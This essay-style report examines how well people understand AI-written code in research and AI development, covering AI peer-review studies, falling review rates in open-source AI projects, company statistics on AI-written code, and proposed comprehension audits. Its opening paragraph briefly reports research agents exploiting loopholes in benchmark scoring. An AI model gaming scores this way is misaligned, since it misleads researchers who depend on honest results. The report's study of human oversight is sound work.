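Reading an agent's notes is a check that takes less effort. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes research agents that pointed out errors in the material their operator had given them, including two identical benchmark files. In four other incidents, agents exploited loopholes in the scoring. Two of those agents had described the exploit in their reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. However, an agent can report only problems it has detected, so its notes would not help with an accidental leak.

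### Errors that AI finds in people's work

In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Lee, Szegda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 review 72 statistical projects by graduate students at the University of Michigan. About five fellow students with access to the code had already reviewed each project, and the instructor had added comments.

The AI found errors that the human reviewers had missed, in code that ran without error messages but calculated the wrong thing. One disease model counted recoveries where it should have counted new infections. Another analysis used simulated data instead of the real data, which made its benchmark score meaningless. Other projects loaded their data in reverse chronological order, or assumed 365 trading days a year when stock markets have about 252.

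The AI also raised only 32% to 36% of the human reviewers' points, depending on its instructions. The points it missed were mostly about what the results meant and whether the argument held together, as were the objections to the papers in Kirgis's study. Without special instructions, the AI made six or seven major criticisms per project that no person had made. Lee and colleagues verified only selected cases, so the share of these criticisms that were correct is unknown.

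In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, while the best human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained nearly nine on average, so the AI may have benefited from listing only its strongest points. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points matched nothing in the human reviews. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, and sometimes lost track of material spread over several files.

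The AI reviewers could also open the code for 74% of the papers. One reviewer noticed that a chemistry program passed a table of numbers to a solver without checking that the solver could handle it, and wrote a short test that made the program fail.

Neither study involved machine-learning code written by AI, but their findings suggest that a model can read unfamiliar research code and detect that it calculates something other than what the text describes. A leak between training and test data would be found the same way. The success rates are less likely to transfer, because agents may make different mistakes from students and scientists, and an AI reviewer may miss the same things as the model that wrote the code. In Kim's study, two AI reviewers raised the same point more often than two people did (21% against 3%), so adding AI reviewers would bring fewer new points than adding people.

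### Which findings on ordinary software should carry over?

People probably understand AI-written experiment code less well than code they wrote themselves, as with other AI-written code, and this may do more harm in research. If a developer doesn't understand her refund code, tests and customers can still expose some of its mistakes. A researcher may have little besides her own understanding of the code to help her notice that a plausible number is wrong. Developers in the acceptance studies got their code to pass its tests while understanding little of it. A good score could similarly lead a researcher to stop checking her code, although nobody seems to have tested this.

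To trust the refund model's score, however, she only needs to know where the messages came from, how the code split them, how it calculated the accuracy and how many versions the agent tried. She may need to read only a few dozen lines to find this out, and she can leave the code that draws the charts to the agent.

The pressure on reviewers should also apply to research code, because an agent can run experiments faster than a person can check them. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They warn that developers may never detect a flaw that reaches a trained model, and that fixing it is expensive because they have to retrain the model.

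Most findings on maintainability matter less here because many experiment scripts never change, but code that many experiments share is an exception. If a hundred experiments load their data with the same leaking function, all hundred scores may be wrong by different amounts. The models that memorise best will gain the most, as in the ticket company's comparison, so researchers could pick the wrong method every time.

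Security flaws such as SQL injection also matter less in a script that no outsider can reach, but other risks remain. One of Kirgis's agents saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's repository. Researchers who install the packages an agent suggests can also be misled by a package name the agent made up.

Agents' success in translating Bun is weak evidence that they can write code for new experiments, which have no old version to match. Repeating a published experiment is more like translating Bun, because there is a result to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents have become much better at repeating published experiments in the past two years.

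How much a silent error matters also depends on what people do with the result. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that engineers often need only a rough idea of how well a model works and can try it on a small scale before relying on it. If the ticket company tried its refund model this way, it would probably notice that the model was no better than the old one. A published claim that one method beats another by two points may never be tested like this.

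They also recommend a safeguard from modelling competitions, where an independent organiser keeps the test data and calculates the scores. A research team could do the same by giving its agents only the training data and scoring the final model once, with code that a person has read. The agents then couldn't train on the test data or use test scores to choose between versions of the model. But if the organiser split the ticket company's messages without removing the duplicates, the model would still score 85.7%.

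## What does the evidence suggest about the software on which AI systems are built?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code, but none of the leading AI companies has published a measure of how well its staff understand that code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. The best outside evidence comes from open-source AI projects. Reviewers there now write about half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024, mostly because the changes they review have become longer.

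### Parts that depend on each other

The software behind an AI system does four main jobs. Data pipelines collect and clean the examples a model learns from, and training systems run the learning on many processors. Serving systems deliver the model's answers to users, and evaluation tools measure how good those answers are. The findings on maintainability matter here because, unlike many experiment scripts, these systems last for years and other people's work depends on them.

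Sculley and colleagues explained in 2015 why such software is hard to maintain. As *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the IoT* (2020) summarises their argument, the code that trains and runs the model is only a small part of the whole, and programmers find it hard to keep the parts separate. The parts depend on each other through data and settings as well as code, so a small change to one can affect others without anyone noticing.

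Suppose the ticket company deploys its refund model, and an agent working on another project then changes the data pipeline to remove currency symbols from customers' messages. The refund model had learned that a message with a dollar sign is often a refund request. After the next training round, it gives these messages lower scores, so the serving system forwards fewer of them to the refund team. The messages that the team receives and labels become training data, which therefore includes fewer real refund requests each time.

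A reviewer could understand every line of the agent's change and still approve it, because refunds don't appear in the cleaning code. An agent can list every program that calls that code much faster than a person can, but the list wouldn't show that a model relies on dollar signs.

Later research has identified more difficulties. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes pipelines in different languages and formats, leftover experimental code and poorly managed settings. In *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes, Alves and colleagues (2025) used a focus group to refine a list of 30 problems in machine-learning code and found 24 of them highly relevant. These problems make the software hard to maintain whether a person or an AI writes it.

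### Reviews in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations. Of these organisations, 179 are AI developers and 45 are larger organisations, such as Google and Microsoft, from which they took only repositories on AI topics. They compared the first three months of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

The researchers looked for three traces of AI: a credit in the version history such as "Generated with Claude Code", a pull request from an agent's own account, and a branch named after a tool. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had at least one. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace and some merge methods erase traces. The researchers left out organisations with almost no visible AI use, so 17% is not an estimate for AI projects in general.

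| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last two rows follow from totals in the paper's appendix. All the figures exclude 42 accounts that merged unusually many pull requests.

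In every month from October 2025 to June 2026, people reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests with detected AI than of those without. The monthly gap ranged from 1 to 18 percentage points, with a median of 8.1. The gap disappears when the researchers average the projects' review rates and weight each project by its number of core contributors. With this weighting, both rates were about 78% in June 2026.

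Suppose a project with 90 contributors merges 100 AI-written changes and reviews 80 of them, while a project with 10 contributors also merges 100 and reviews 40. People reviewed 60% of the changes overall, but the contributor-weighted rate is 76% (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%). The 60% measures how much AI-written code gets reviewed, while the 76% is closer to what a typical contributor sees. The absence of a gap therefore suggests that the low review rate comes from a few projects that merge many AI-written changes per contributor, rather than from a general habit of merging AI-written code without review.

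The 42 high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. People reviewed 49% of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. By then, the accounts made 15% of all merged pull requests but nearly 40% of those that no second person had reviewed.

Bodkin and colleagues call the accounts "automated" in their abstract, but they selected them only by volume and did not check whether AI wrote the code, so the finding may not be about people who run many agents. The low rate also predates coding agents. In the repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of these accounts' pull requests in June 2026, so much of the fall comes from repositories that joined the sample later.

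### Do fewer comments mean less understanding?

Comments per line fell both because reviewers wrote fewer comments and because changes got longer. The average reviewed pull request without detected AI grew by about two-thirds, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter. Pull requests with detected AI received as many comments as those without, but they were longer, so they had fewer comments per line.

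Fewer comments per line could still mean a less thorough review, since longer changes take more reading. But the line counts include generated files and copied libraries, which reviewers have little reason to read closely.

It is also hard to blame coding agents for the whole decline, because about half of it had happened by October 2025, in a quarter when only about 3% of pull requests showed traces of AI. Undetected AI use may explain the early part of the decline. Among 337 regular contributors, the median amount of submitted code rose to 2.8 times its early-2024 level, and even those with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much.

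Comments are an uncertain sign of whether a reviewer understands a change. A reviewer who writes none may have asked an agent to explain the change instead of asking the author, and a reviewer who comments may have only pasted in AI-written text.

Bodkin and colleagues cite two older studies to support their use of comment rate. In one, reviewers named understanding the change as their main challenge. In the other, participation in reviews predicted how many defects appeared after release. These findings make a large fall in comments worth investigating, but they don't show that reviewers understand half as much as before. Bodkin and colleagues use comment rate only to decide where to look more closely, and they warn that a steady rate doesn't prove good understanding either. Researchers could test the link between comments and understanding by questioning reviewers about changes they had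 approved with and without comments.

### What the companies disclose

The systems that train the leading models are mostly private, so outsiders depend on what the companies publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged production lines that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking has gaps and some of the remaining lines were also generated automatically.

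In its more recent filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. From July to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" and that Anthropic acknowledges outsiders haven't verified several of its internal measures. Anthropic also benefits from reporting high figures because they help advertise Claude Code.

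Anthropic had earlier said that the typical engineer's output in the second quarter was 8 times the 2024 level. A jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter suggests that the two figures may measure different things. The first measures code merged by a typical engineer, while the second is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise greatly.

Even so, an increase of this size leaves engineers little time to read the code. If an engineer wrote 100 lines a day in 2024 and is now responsible for 4,500, reading them at ten lines a minute would take seven and a half hours. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck.

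The company defines good code as code that works and that another engineer can understand and build on. It has measurements of whether the code works, such as how often staff have to correct Claude, although another copy of Claude judges whether a session succeeded. Its only evidence on whether engineers can understand and build on the code is the opinion of its employees, many of whom believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is now about as good.

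Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. The share was practically zero at the start of the year, according to *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary). Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) adds that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work that the company measured. However, a person can approve a result without understanding it, and the 26% figure does not measure what supervisors understand.

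In September 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that people still set research priorities and judge results. Over the previous six months, more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, according to OpenAI figures reported in Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*.

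*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report published in November, found that the share of these tasks that agents completed without help rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from researchers handing over different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

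Agents did worst on some of the software that AI systems run on. Without help, they succeeded in 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but in only 25% of tasks writing code for serving systems. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a rate of 43% for building research infrastructure, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Hidden dependencies of the kind Sculley described may be one reason, but we can't tell from these figures.

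None of these rates measures comprehension. A researcher who intervenes may have found the flaw in the agent's design, or may only have pasted in an error message. If she doesn't intervene, the code may have been right, or she may not have checked it. The rate of unassisted success can therefore rise whether people's understanding improves, declines or stays the same.

### What employees say

Individual employees describe a loss of understanding that is less visible in the companies' figures. Daniel Selsam, the OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code, also wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people were still reading the code about one to one and a half model generations ago. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize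 I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

These statements show that some people who build AI systems have stopped reading much of the code. They don't show how many, because these people weren't a random sample. Selsam was writing a statement about the risks of AI, and Anthropic chose its quotations from internal discussions.

Other widely repeated statements are about writing code rather than reading it. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*), but an engineer in his position could still read every line.

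### Faults in AI infrastructure

Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade in its training infrastructure began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the affected computers and little other information. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that caused the crashes, then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

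The case shows that an agent can investigate a large system quickly when the failure is obvious. Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the upgrade, so the case isn't evidence that AI-written code caused the fault. A silent error that only made a model's score slightly too high would not have given an agent such a clear signal.

Anthropic also examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them before release. This is useful because people had missed all of them, but Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate. It attributes the faulty code to its engineers, so the analysis doesn't compare AI-written code with human-written code.

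Such a comparison would require companies to record, for each fault, who or what wrote the code and who reviewed it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan's group that comes close. Companies would examine how severe past defects were, how long they went unnoticed, and how much human and automated review the code had received. Bodkin objects that this method reveals a loss of oversight only after it has done damage.

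### Examining people instead of code

Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose "comprehension audits", in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of work. The work might be an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and could include hundreds of pull requests. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for it, even if agents wrote all the code.

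The auditors study the work without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice. It resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last up to 90 minutes. Participants may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions. The auditors expect three levels of understanding:

- Deep understanding of the design, of how the code behaves and of the decisions made along the way.
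- Good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis behind them.
- Only limited understanding of why the trained model behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain this.

A team can pass, pass on condition that it closes a gap, or fail. A single critical gap is enough to fail. The company must then pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands. After repeated failures, the department loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal.

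Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tests many versions of a model and automatically forwards the best one. The team's leader explains the design well and says that the software ignores any test run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where this happens. The software actually fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs, so it could select a version that never completed its safety test. The team fails, although colleagues had reviewed every pull request.

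In a second fictional case, an engineer can't explain an odd benchmark result, but he knows the possible causes and why he put off investigating. He passes the audit even though his reasoning is partly wrong, because the audit is meant to find people who don't know what their system does, which is a narrower aim than finding bad research.

### Would the audits work?

Nobody had tried the audits when Bodkin and colleagues wrote their paper, and an AI model drafted both example cases. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give independent evaluators access similar to employees' access, but neither has committed to testing what its staff understand.

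A company could audit only a sample of its work. If auditors choose at random and always recognise a failure, then:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If teams would fail on a quarter of all work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. A small sample is much less useful for estimating how common failures are. Four failures in 17 audits would be consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 50%.

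The audits themselves seem to require little time for a large company, but experts who could do them are scarce. Bodkin and colleagues plan a trial of 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the auditors' training and access. Staff would spend more time than this understanding their work well enough to pass. A team that now merges many times as much code as it did in 2024 might have to slow down considerably. The slowdown is intended, but it also gives competing companies a reason to weaken the proposal.

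The threat of an audit may change behaviour even if auditors examine little of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully. They would bar managers from using audit results in performance reviews, to discourage developers from bluffing or hiding what they don't understand.

Another objection concerns the rule that a team passes if at least one member can answer each question. Five people who each understand a fifth of a system may not know how the fifths interact. Requiring one person to know everything would be unrealistic, since large projects have always divided up knowledge, so the auditors would ask about interactions within a single piece of work. They could still miss a dependency between two teams, such as the one between the ticket company's data pipeline and its refund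 model, because each team might explain its own part perfectly.

The planned trial also can't establish whether the audits detect gaps in staff's understanding. If the auditors find none, the staff may understand their work or the questions may be too easy. Researchers could test the audits by including some teams that had studied their code closely and others that had accepted an agent's code unread, without telling the auditors which was which.
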